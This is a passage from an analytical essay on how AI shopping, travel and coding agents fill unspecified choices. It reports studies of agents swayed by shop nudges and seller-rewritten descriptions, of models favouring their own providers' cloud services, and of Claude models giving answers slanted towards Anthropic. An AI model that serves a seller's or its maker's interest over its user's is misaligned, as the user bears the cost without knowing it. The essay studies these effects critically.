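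Taking the default was often sensible, because it was the basket with the most prizes. With the default on offer, GPT-4o's average earnings rose from 163 points to 180, and people's rose from 161 to 175. But a player who always takes the default also takes it when another basket is better.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A user planning a meal for friends asked the agent to "select your preferred product in each category" at an online grocer, which offered two products in each of six categories. The researchers promoted each product equally often, so an agent that ignored the promotion would choose the promoted product half the time.

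| How the shop promoted a product | Chosen with reasoning off | Chosen with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| It had already selected the product | 92% | 86% |
| It said the product had the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning but 48% with it, so reasoning removed the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the product with the satisfaction claim. That isn't obviously a mistake, since an agent that knows nothing about the user's friends has little other information. Keeping a product merely because the shop preselected it is harder to defend.

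An agent that follows such cues lets the shop settle what the user left unspecified, and the shop, unlike the agent, has a stake in the outcome. Sellers can also learn what an agent responds to, so a preference for certain wording may start as an accident of training and end up benefiting whichever seller discovers it. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite the description of one product on each page. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's purchases by 23.6 percentage points.

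Users can override these tendencies, though not precisely. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the extra lines had almost no effect. When told that the user valued such recommendations, the models followed them almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. A traveller who mentions a tight budget might therefore get the cheapest flight regardless of the layover, which is how the trouble with the flight from Melbourne began.

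### Which site an item comes from

Agents also favour certain websites. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), 12 models searched the web for products, places to stay and scholarly papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position in the results. Ten models favoured items from Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which also sells hotel rooms. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target.

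These preferences can outweigh what the user asked for. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a site the agent avoided, the agent typically selected the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time. Swapping only the site names and addresses also changed the agents' choices. In the shopping tests, a favoured site's name raised an item's chance of selection by between 19 percentage points (GPT-5.4 nano) and 65 (Llama 4 Maverick).

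Song and colleagues then showed how such a preference can arise. They trained three small models to choose between two products from shops with invented names, such as Kelto and Varnis. The right answer was always the product that better met the request, so the training labels didn't reflect a liking for either shop. In 80% of the training pairs, the better product came from the same shop. Afterwards, when two products were equally good, the models chose that shop's product 70–75% of the time. When the shop's products had been better in only 20% of the training pairs, the models chose them 25–29% of the time.

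The same method can remove a preference. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress in 54–63% of equal pairs. Training in which Amazon's products were better exactly half the time reduced this to 50–52%. Instructions worked less well. When a product's price was missing, agents sometimes assumed that a favoured shop would be cheap. Telling them that the shop had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference, but supplying the price weakened the preference.

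Newer models therefore do not clearly do better. GPT-5 and o3 showed almost no order effect on matched products, and reasoning helps some 2026 models resist preselected options. But those models still follow claims about popularity. Song and colleagues also found that newer Llama and Qwen models had stronger site preferences than older ones. Most of the models they tested were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

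### Does a position effect encode a preference?

A default encodes a group's preference only if it would have been different had the group wanted something else. Suppose raters taught an agent to book refundable tickets. If they had not cared about refunds, the agent would book the cheaper fare, so the default passes this test. GPT-4.1's tendency to buy products shown in the top left corner does not seem to pass, because it would presumably have remained even if raters had wanted entirely different products.

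At least part of the position effect is a tendency that nobody wanted. Shops often put popular products in the top row, so an agent could have learned that products there are good choices. But this can't explain why GPT-4.1 favours the left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right, or why Gemini 2.5 Flash's preview version favoured the bottom row.

A position effect can still pass on a preference that it does not encode. A travel site may list certain flights first because they suit most travellers or because an airline paid. If an agent favours options near the top of the page, its choices will reflect the site's reasons for ranking them there.

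Site preferences are a mixed case. In the experiment with invented shops, different judgements about the products would have produced a different favourite shop, so the default depends on those judgements. However, the model turned judgements about products into a preference about shops. Premise 3 is right that such judgements can shape the agent, but the argument's conclusion doesn't follow for this default, because preferring the better product didn't amount to preferring Kelto.

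### Causing a default, endorsing it and leaving it alone

A developer causes a default when something the developer did in training produced it, whether or not anyone noticed. The developer endorses a default when they know about it and want the agent to behave that way. They leave a default uncorrected when they know about it, would not have chosen it, and release the model anyway.

Google presumably caused Gemini 2.5 Flash to switch from the bottom row to the top, but it is hard to imagine anyone there wanting it to. A developer can also endorse a default that it never planned. It might find that its model favoured refundable fares because of travel blogs in the training text, decide that this suited most customers, and add it to its behaviour document. Whether a default is an accident or company policy is a more pressing question when an agent favours its own maker's products, because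 the company gains from leaving that default alone.

Premise 3 is that raters and developers shaped the agent, which requires only that they caused its defaults. The conclusion is about their preferences, and causing a default doesn't establish a preference for it. Someone who accidentally dents a car door has shaped the door without preferring it dented.

A defender of the argument can reply that a developer who measures a quirk and ships the model anyway has in part chosen the quirk, and cannot later call it an accident. The developer may have no preference for that particular behaviour, but has decided that users will live with it. Developers can easily find many such quirks. Allouah and colleagues have published their mock shop and suggest that developers or outside testers publish a profile of each model's shopping habits. Halimeh and colleagues likewise suggest that developers report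 how susceptible each model is to common nudges.

How far a default is the developer's choice depends on whether the developer could have changed it. Balanced training data nearly removed the preference for Amazon from three small models, so a company that knew of a similar preference and did nothing would have largely chosen to keep it. Other traits are harder to remove. According to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, removing the sample answers that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The traits the team studied in Gemini include negative emotion and confusion about the date. A developer that has tried and failed to remove a trait can still decide whether to release the model and whether to warn users.

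Even when a company knowingly ships a model with a quirk, the decision reflects its priorities rather than a preference for the behaviour. It may have thought the quirk too minor to justify a delay, or assigned its engineers to a more dangerous problem. A traveller whose agent overpays by choosing the flight at the top of the page can blame the company for tolerating the quirk, even though the company had no view about which flight she should take.

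## What developers decide and why their defaults last

Developers choose some of an agent's defaults deliberately and publish them. These published defaults are the best evidence for the developer half of premise 3, since a company that writes a default down endorses it. But users who notice a default they don't want can often ask for something else, so the default's effect also depends on premise 5, that users seldom notice the difference or correct it.

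### What the companies have written down

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority to settle conflicts between them. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) had five levels. Nobody can override root rules, which are mostly prohibitions, for example against contributing to a catastrophe or breaking the law. Only OpenAI can change system rules, which lets it treat teenagers differently from adults. The three lower levels are defaults that operators can change, defaults that both operators and users can change, and guidelines, which even a hint can override. OpenAI put as much as it could at the lowest level to avoid being paternalistic. When an operator and a user disagree, the operator's instruction usually takes precedence.

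The October 2026 version has a similar order. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI also added defaults on human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An agent that plans a trip by making every unspecified choice without telling the traveller fits poorly with that aim, and so does one that asks so many questions that the traveller gives up on it.

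Anthropic's constitution contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of causing mass casualties, and leaves most other behaviour to Claude's judgement. Operators can adjust Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them within the limits operators set. A few protections for users hold regardless of the operator's instructions. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

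OpenAI and Anthropic both give guidance on when an agent should ask the user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compares an agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work, who may take only the actions and incur only the costs that the client has accepted. The client's agreement can be implicit. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight has agreed to a purchase, but it is unclear whether she has agreed to a nonrefundable one. OpenAI wants its models to prefer reversible actions and avoid bad surprises, but to balance this against finishing the task quickly. Askell and colleagues make a similar trade-off at Anthropic. Waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working or to make its choices clear and reversible. But a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

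Under either policy, an agent has good reason to ask about a nonrefundable fare. It has less reason to ask about a thirty-hour layover on a refundable ticket, because the traveller can still cancel, though only if she reads the itinerary before the refund period ends.

The companies also write down how even-handed their models should be. Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political questions and generally keep its own opinions to itself, though an operator that runs a debating app can ask for one-sided arguments. OpenAI promises never to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity. Anthropic goes further and says that, apart from legal, financial and reputational harm to the company, its interests should have no special weight in Claude's advice. Yet Betley and colleagues found that Claude models rated an AI bubble as less likely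 to burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, so the company seems to have caused a default that its own written policy rejects.

These documents give an agent much more guidance on how to handle a gap in its instructions than on what to fill it with. An agent that respects its scope, prefers reversible actions and stays politically neutral still has to pick between Doha and Los Angeles. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in October 2026 have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding how much a traveller's time is worth is one of those difficult cases.

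### How much the public has changed

Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI accepts that no amount of intelligence would let a model work out the right trade-offs, because people disagree about values. This disagreement is a reason to ask people outside the company.

*Collective alignment* reports that OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in 2025 about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with its Model Spec, and the company adopted some changes where they didn't. OpenAI attributes several improvements in the September 2025 version to this process. It mentions no further survey in its release notes for the revisions of December 2025, August 2026 and October 2026.

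The 75 principles that Sana and colleagues used to test their models came from a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public for rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and later added one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

In both projects the public supplied evidence, in Coyne's sense, but had no authority. The companies picked the questions and decided which disagreements to act on. The broad agreement in OpenAI's results counts against premise 4 for the behaviours OpenAI asked about. It is weak evidence about purchases, since someone can approve of a model's caution on medical questions and still dislike the hotels it books.

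### Coding models and their makers' services

A developer may gain when its agent makes a particular choice that the user left open. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that models favor their own providers when choosing services for software. Programs often depend on outside services, for instance to store files or convert speech to text, and several large companies sell rival versions. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which the user needed such a service but named no supplier. They tested ten models, each linked to one of five suppliers: Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, and Microsoft together with its partner OpenAI. As controls, they also tested three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no such link.

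Choosing Google's service isn't proof of favouritism by a Google model, because that service might be the popular choice. Catal and colleagues therefore measured

bias = model's rate of choosing its affiliate's service − controls' rate of choosing that same service

and averaged it over the scenarios. In one scenario, about passing messages between programs, every model wrote code for Google's service except Amazon's models, which wrote code for Amazon's. Google's models get a bias of zero there, because the controls made the same choice. Amazon's models get a large one.

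The table shows the bias in percentage points, first when the models wrote individual pieces of code and then when they worked as agents building a ten-file program.

| Model | Individual pieces of code | Working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | below 0 | +16.3 |

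Six of the ten models favoured their affiliate in individual pieces of code more than chance would easily explain. The researchers also tested seven of the models as agents, and all seven favoured their affiliate when they built whole programs. Listing the rival services in the request did not reliably reduce the bias. It cut Nova Pro's bias as an agent from 51 points to about 11, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13 to 20.

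Models also tended to stay with the supplier they chose first. The last four files in each program did separate jobs, such as translating text or checking it for unsafe content, which any supplier's service could have done. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file 75.6% of the time, and when it did, Google accounted for 90.3% of the choices in those later files. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus started with an Alibaba service only 4.5% of the time, but when it did, Alibaba accounted for 77.8% of the later choices. A human programmer might also stay with one supplier to have a single bill and set of passwords. This is often sensible, but it makes the first choice matter more, and moving a finished program to another supplier can be expensive.

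The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished facing a momentous choice from drifting. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes drifting as entering a future through inertia, circumstance or the momentum of a procedure. A small company whose coding agent picked a Google service in the first file may drift into paying Google for years without ever deciding to buy the service. Ji observes that the lives people drift into can turn out well, and Google's service may likewise be excellent.

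Catal and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of intent. A Google model may favour Google's services because it trained on more of Google's documentation, and the controls can't account for every difference between the services. Whatever the cause, the defaults they found favour the companies linked to the models, though they tested no Anthropic models and newer models may behave differently.

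### Advertising and purchases

Advertising gives developers a more direct interest in what users buy. In January 2026, OpenAI planned to test ads below ChatGPT's answers for logged-in users of the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan, according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026). OpenAI promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answer and let users dismiss them. The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

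OpenAI also commits in the Model Spec to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model's accuracy if a company trained it to earn advertising money. This is a fair question about incentives, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trains its models this way. The commitment concerns the company's intentions, which outsiders can't inspect, but they can test whether a model favours advertisers, much as Catal and colleagues tested for favouritism towards cloud services.

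Purchases inside the conversation raise a subtler problem. When OpenAI introduced them in September 2025, it said in *Buy it in ChatGPT* that sellers would pay a fee on completed sales but could not pay for a place in the product results. However, when several sellers offered the same product, their ranking depended partly on whether they had enabled OpenAI's checkout. OpenAI said this was to make the experience smoother for users, which is plausible because they can buy without leaving the conversation. But the same ranking also brings OpenAI its fee, so the company's interest can influence a close decision even if nobody acts against the user.

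Advertising labels protect people who read the page, but they do much less for a user whose agent reads it, compares the offers and reports a single purchase. Halimeh and colleagues found that agents readily follow a shop's claims about customer satisfaction, so an agent may be swayed by a promotion that its user would have recognised and discounted. Keeping advertisements out of the answer is a useful safeguard for a chatbot, but with an agent it matters more what influenced the purchase.

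Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated where these incentives might lead. In the simulation, a platform decides how to rank six sellers, and the sellers decide how heavily to embellish their descriptions and how much to bid for prominence. The shopping agent is a formula that scores each product as

α × quality − β × price + bias

where the bias term rewards a high position, a badge or a skilful description. Affonso set its size partly from measurements of real agents, including those by Allouah and colleagues. The platform and the sellers then learned by trial and error what paid best.

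Consumers' average gain, measured as quality minus price, was 0.303 when the platform ranked by quality and no seller embellished. It fell by 27% when only the platform learned to exploit the agent, and by 37% when the sellers learned too. When only the sellers learned, the platform still ranked by quality and the gain rose by almost 10%. Better sellers had larger profit margins and could spend more on their descriptions, so persuasive writing mostly helped good products. In a further test with fixed rankings, the sellers' tactics harmed consumers only when the platform ranked purely by bids.

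These losses occur in a simulated market, and nobody has yet observed them in a real one. The simulated agent also never learns, whereas a developer could retrain an agent that kept overpaying. The simulation is most useful for showing that the platform and the sellers can exploit the same weakness without any agreement between them.

### Why people keep defaults

People often keep defaults they would not have chosen. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Madrian and Shea studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Among employees hired in the year before the change, who had to sign up themselves, 49% were in the plan. Among those hired afterwards, 86% were, although they had had less time to join. So for about 37 in every hundred employees, being in the plan depended on the default.

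Many of the new employees also kept the contribution rate and investment fund that the company had picked for them, 3% of pay in a cautious money market fund. Few earlier employees had chosen that combination, so the default did not match what most staff would have chosen themselves.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise an option's share from 50% to 75%. The effects varied widely, and in two studies making an option the default made people less likely to choose it. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) points out that some researchers find no evidence that nudges as a whole have an effect after correcting for journals' preference for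 positive results. This is a good reason to distrust the average, but less reason to doubt a 37-point jump at a single company.

A default can last for three reasons. People may know that they could change it but not get round to it (inertia), they may assume that whoever set it knew best (implied advice), or they may not notice that there was a choice. Madrian and Shea thought that inertia and implied advice both contributed to their results. Koralus uses the same example to describe the third reason, saying that some employees stay in a plan because they never look at the paperwork, and have to give up time to get their choice back.

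*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, helps to separate these causes. In a field experiment with Americans who searched the web on desktop computers, the researchers made Google users actively choose a search engine. Microsoft's Bing gained only 1.1 percentage points of market share, so something other than the effort of switching evidently kept most people with Google. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, 33% of those who accepted wanted to keep using it. Many people had underestimated a product they rarely used. When the researchers changed people's default from Google to Bing, many never changed it back, which Allcott and colleagues attribute to continued inattention.

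Nearly everyone chose Google when asked, but the second result shows that their answers depended on what they had tried, and Google's default position had affected what they tried. The first result alone therefore doesn't show that the default hardly mattered.

### When the agent has already acted

These studies concern people who could see the default, or at least had a form that mentioned it. An agent's user may see only the finished booking, and the three causes don't all apply equally well in that case.

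Inertia works differently with an agent, because the difficulty of changing a default depends on whether the agent has already acted. Beforehand, changing it can be easier than it was for the employees, because the traveller only needs to add "refundable, please". Afterwards it can be much harder. She has to cancel a ticket, lose a fee and search again, and a company that wants to leave the cloud supplier its agent chose has to rewrite code.

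A default probably carries less implied advice when an agent uses it to fill a particular gap in the user's instructions. An employee can take a 3% contribution rate as a recommendation only if she knows the rate is 3%. A traveller who reads "Booked: $1,140, departing Tuesday" can't take the lack of a refund as advice, because she hasn't thought about refunds. She may instead trust the agent to choose well in general, which gives her less reason to check the details. People can place too much trust even in an agent they helped to design.

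Of the reasons people keep a default, not noticing it applies best to AI agents. A retirement contribution appears on every payslip and a search engine's name appears at every search, but the flights an agent rejected appear nowhere. To object to the flight it booked, the traveller has to imagine an alternative, such as one that cost $60 more but would have saved her a night on an airport floor. Like the Google users who hadn't tried Bing, she may be content only because she doesn't know about a better option.

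This makes premise 5 plausible for small, invisible choices but less so for conspicuous ones, since few travellers would overlook a thirty-hour layover. The evidence is also indirect. To settle the matter, researchers would have to watch people use agents for their own purchases, show them the rejected options afterwards and count how often they wished the agent had chosen differently.

### Published, adjustable and easy to leave

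A developer can reply that its defaults are public and that anyone can change them. Publication does help. OpenAI argues that a public document lets people tell a bug from a feature. The mismatch between Anthropic's constitution and Claude's view of Anthropic is an example, but researchers measured it, not ordinary users. A traveller is unlikely to read a behaviour document before booking a flight, and would find little in it about refunds. OpenAI's document also lost most of its style guidance in October 2026, which presumably leaves more to the model's judgement and less for anyone to look up.

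People can adjust a default only if they know it exists. This is a particular problem with operators' instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that users may not be aware of these instructions and that operators' and users' goals may conflict. Even a setting that users have deliberately changed can shift. OpenAI lets ChatGPT's paying users choose how long a model thinks before answering. In January 2026, while shortening the standard setting, it accidentally shortened the extended setting too. OpenAI disclosed the mistake and restored the extended setting in early February, but for several weeks people who had asked for more thinking got less than before.

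A second reply, that dissatisfied users can go elsewhere, applies mainly to defaults that users notice. OpenAI relied on this argument when it gave operators wide latitude, expecting that those who restricted their users too much would lose out to competitors. Every user can perceive length, tone and speed, and OpenAI has adjusted such defaults in response to users. It shortened thinking times because it saw that users preferred faster answers, and it revised a model's tone in March 2026 after complaints about teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". But users don't complain about a slightly worse fare, or a cloud service chosen in the first of ten files, so the company has nothing to respond to.

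Switching agents is also a poor way to escape a single default. A user who dislikes only how an agent handles refunds must give up the whole product, and its replacement will have other defaults that she has yet to discover. She also can't always keep a model whose behavior she has learned. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and planned to retire it from ordinary ChatGPT use on 23 December. On the same day that OpenAI revised the Spec, it also made one version of GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and Go plans, while leaving the main version for higher-paying subscribers unchanged. A user's defaults can therefore depend on when she logs in and what she pays.

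### How much power is there in a popular default?

The most persuasive reply is that a default most people would choose anyway, which lawyers call majoritarian, gives a developer little power. If 95% of travellers want to avoid thirty-hour layovers, an agent that avoids them changes nothing for those travellers. A reasonable measure of a default's power is the share of people whose outcome would differ under another default. By that measure, the retirement plan's default had a lot of power, since it changed the outcome for 37% of people, while a rule against thirty-hour layovers has little.

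A small share of users can still be many people. Suppose that 5% of travellers would have chosen differently and that nine in ten of them never notice the default. The default then determines the outcome for 4.5% of travellers, or 450,000 in every ten million.

Popular defaults also don't guarantee that most travellers would approve of the whole booking. Suppose an agent fills ten gaps and 90% of travellers would approve of each choice. If their disagreements are unrelated, only about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power) would approve of all ten. The other 65% would change at least one choice. Many of these changes would be trivial, but a developer can't defend the whole booking by pointing out that most people agree with each part.

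The measure also depends on what people would choose if they knew the alternatives. Nearly all of Google's users picked Google when asked, but a third of those who spent two weeks with Bing changed their minds. A developer that checks its defaults by asking users whether they are satisfied may be measuring how used to those defaults they have become.

One objection is that this isn't really power, because every gap has to be filled somehow. In a similar argument about nudges, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says that people always choose in some setting, so it is pointless to object to settings as such. Koralus replies that a setting can be unavoidable without anyone having designed it. Many old cities grew without a planner, and calling their streets "urban planning" stretches the term. Some of an agent's habits are similarly unplanned. For example, probably nobody at OpenAI decided that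 GPT-4.1 should buy whatever is in the top left corner.

A developer is still responsible for a quirk in its agent that it didn't choose but could correct, especially if it profits from leaving the quirk in place. It may profit this way when the agent favours the company's own cloud services. It probably doesn't profit from the agent's preference for short layovers, unless an airline starts paying for that preference.

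## What the sameness of AI answers and choices shows

Switching agents frees a user from an unwanted default only if the new agent behaves differently, and often it doesn't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". Models can agree for several reasons, some unrelated to raters, so agreement by itself doesn't show that the tastes of a few raters and companies have spread to every model.

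Homogenisation, a loss of variety, comes in three kinds that are easy to confuse:

- A model repeats itself when it gives nearly the same answer every time someone makes the same request.
- Models agree when different companies' models give similar answers.
- People's choices converge when people who would have chosen differently end up with the same things because agents chose for them.

A model that repeats itself has a stable default, which may or may not suit its users. Agreement between models makes a default harder to avoid, which supports premise 5. Only converging choices bear directly on premise 4, that raters and developers have different preferences from the user. If a hundred travellers would have booked forty different hotels and their agents book only three, most of the travellers do not get the hotel they would have picked. They may still be no worse off, since the agents may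 have found three bargains that the travellers would have missed.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence is about answers rather than choices. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests that have many good answers, such as requests for a motto or a metaphor. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and discuss 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness.

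To compare the answers, they used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For each model and request, Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, a figure they offer only as a guide to the scale.

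Different models' answers were nearly as similar. The average similarity for a pair of models ranged from 71% to 82%, though these percentages are similarity scores, not shares of identical answers. Some answers did match word for word. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group wrote that it is a weaver. Jiang and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities.

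### What survives the reanalysis

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object mainly to the 0.8 threshold. Answers to the same request share a topic, a language, a rough length and a chatty tone, so they score far above unrelated answers even when their ideas differ. For example, "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" are both short, poetic sentences about time. From answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, the researchers picked pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, once by clustering the embeddings and once by having a language model label the ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The lowest average similarities between models in the original study, about 0.71, are therefore roughly what one would expect from answers with different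 ideas.

Models do repeat ideas, though less than the original figures suggest. When Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to add variety, 61.2% of their same-request pairs still exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models. The river appeared in 80.5% of them. The rest fell into many small groups, including glaciers, candles and pickpockets, rather than a second large one. In the original paper's data, 90.2% of the metaphors used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

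The answers were more varied than that description suggests, but their sameness is still a concern. Much of the variety came from five models that often offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1% used the river. This higher figure is more relevant to an agent, which has to choose a single booking.

Jiang and colleagues did not compare the models with people, which is a more serious gap in the evidence. The comparison of time to a river goes back to Heraclitus, and a group of people might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but dropped the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

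They also found that rewording a request raises the measured variety. One version began by telling the model that it was "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and they did not test whether the new metaphors were any good. The result shows that users and developers can reduce the repetition without retraining a model. It doesn't change the default, because a user who asks for something unexpected has already specified part of what the default would otherwise decide.

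### Compared with people

Parikh's census includes a human comparison and counts exact matches instead of using embeddings. He asked each model for a one-word example of 96 kinds of thing, usually eight times. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. Models that didn't give the most common answer still tended to agree with one another. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard". The one-word limit did not cause the pattern, since "oak" was just as dominant when models could reply freely.

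For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with records of the examples people name. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them, and largely left out answers that people often give second, such as "orange" and "tomato". A related study by Wenger and Kenett in *PNAS Nexus*, summarised in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), found that models' answers on standard creativity tests resembled one another far more than people's did, even after allowing for how the answers were structured. These tasks are much simpler than planning a trip, but for simple tasks the human baseline that had been missing now supports the original claim.

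Whether models are growing more alike depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) used embeddings and found that creative answers from different model families moved closer together over three years. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared open models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures. The distance between models fell by 10% when the researchers used embeddings, but rose by 9.6% when they matched answers sentence by sentence. The sentence-level measure correlated more strongly with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing (0.61 against 0.42).

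Among the measures that clearly changed, 17 of 22 showed each model's own answers becoming more similar, and 14 of 21 showed answers from different models becoming less similar. Current models differ most in vocabulary, headings and how they open and close an answer. A user who switches agents may therefore notice a new tone and layout but get much the same suggestion.

### When an agent chooses for many people

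*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of what happens to people's choices, which the evidence above does not show. The studies examined how distinctive and how varied each person's choices were.

Study 1 used old Facebook data from 1,000 Americans. For each person, the researchers drew 50 pairs of pages that the person followed and had GPT-4o choose which page to follow next. A generic agent received no information about the person. A personalised agent received the person's age, gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile based on their posts. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random. They counted a set of choices as more distinctive when its pages had fewer followers.

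Both agents leaned towards popular pages. Their choices were less distinctive than the random picks, by d = 0.21 for the generic agent and d = 0.08 for the personalised one. The measure d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The personalised agent narrowed the range of topics more than the generic one (d = 0.31 against 0.21).

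The study's design limits what we can conclude about premise 4 from these figures. The user already liked both pages in every pair, so the agent could only pick something she had shown interest in. If she follows both Eminem, who has 12,353 followers in the data, and Edith Piaf, who has 69, an agent that picks Eminem favours one of her tastes over another rather than imposing someone else's. The researchers also didn't ask which page she liked better. If people tend to care more about the popular pages they follow, the agent may have represented them better than the coin flip did. But an agent in a real shop can choose things its user would never have considered, so the study may understate how much delegation changes people's choices.

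Study 2 compared agents' choices with people's own. The 348 participants each browsed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and picked 10 to 15 of each. GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of items for each person from the same lists. The personalised version was given a 20-line summary of the person's past ChatGPT messages. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from people's as values of d, where a positive value means the agents' figure was higher.

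| Agent | Distinctiveness | Spread across genres | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Personalised | +0.74 | about 0 | −0.18 |

The generic agent chose far more mainstream items than people did, though from a slightly wider range, measured by how much the items' descriptions differed. The personalised agent chose more distinctive items than people did, but from a narrower range.

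A personalised agent's picks can become more distinctive without matching people's tastes any better. For example, an agent can give Ana and Ben different obscure films without giving either of them the films they would have chosen. For most versions of the agent, people with unusual tastes were hardly more likely to receive unusual picks than people with ordinary tastes. Versions that saw what a person had already picked in the same domain did better on this test, especially when they chose all the items at once.

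An agent's choices also varied less when it made them one at a time. Matz and colleagues gave an agent a person's own picks and had it choose further items. When it chose them all at once, its spread across genres was close to that person's, but when it chose one at a time and added each choice to the record it was working from, the spread fell about 1.4 standard deviations below people's own. Each pick made a similar next pick more likely. An agent that buys a user's groceries every week and learns from what it bought works more like the agent that chose one item at a time.

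Shopping agents may have a similar effect on what people buy. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes early evidence that agents concentrate demand on a few products, though Allouah and colleagues found that those products differ from model to model.

### Convergence without bad taste

The large effect for the generic agent is the best evidence here that a default can differ from what users would have chosen. The effect could occur even if raters had ordinary tastes. Suppose 30% of viewers would pick a certain blockbuster and no other film would attract more than 5%. An agent that has no information about individual viewers does best by choosing the blockbuster every time. That choice is wrong for 70% of viewers, and it raises the blockbuster's share from 30% to 100%.

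That would happen even if the raters were a perfect sample of the viewers. So Premise 4 can be true of most individual users even when raters and users, as groups, want exactly the same things. In that case, it would help to learn something about each viewer, but not to recruit different raters.

The same reasoning explains why people's choices can converge even when each agent does as well as it can. A person who had to choose a film for a stranger would probably pick the blockbuster too. Agents differ in scale, because a single model makes that guess for millions of strangers.

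### Four coding agents with the same habits

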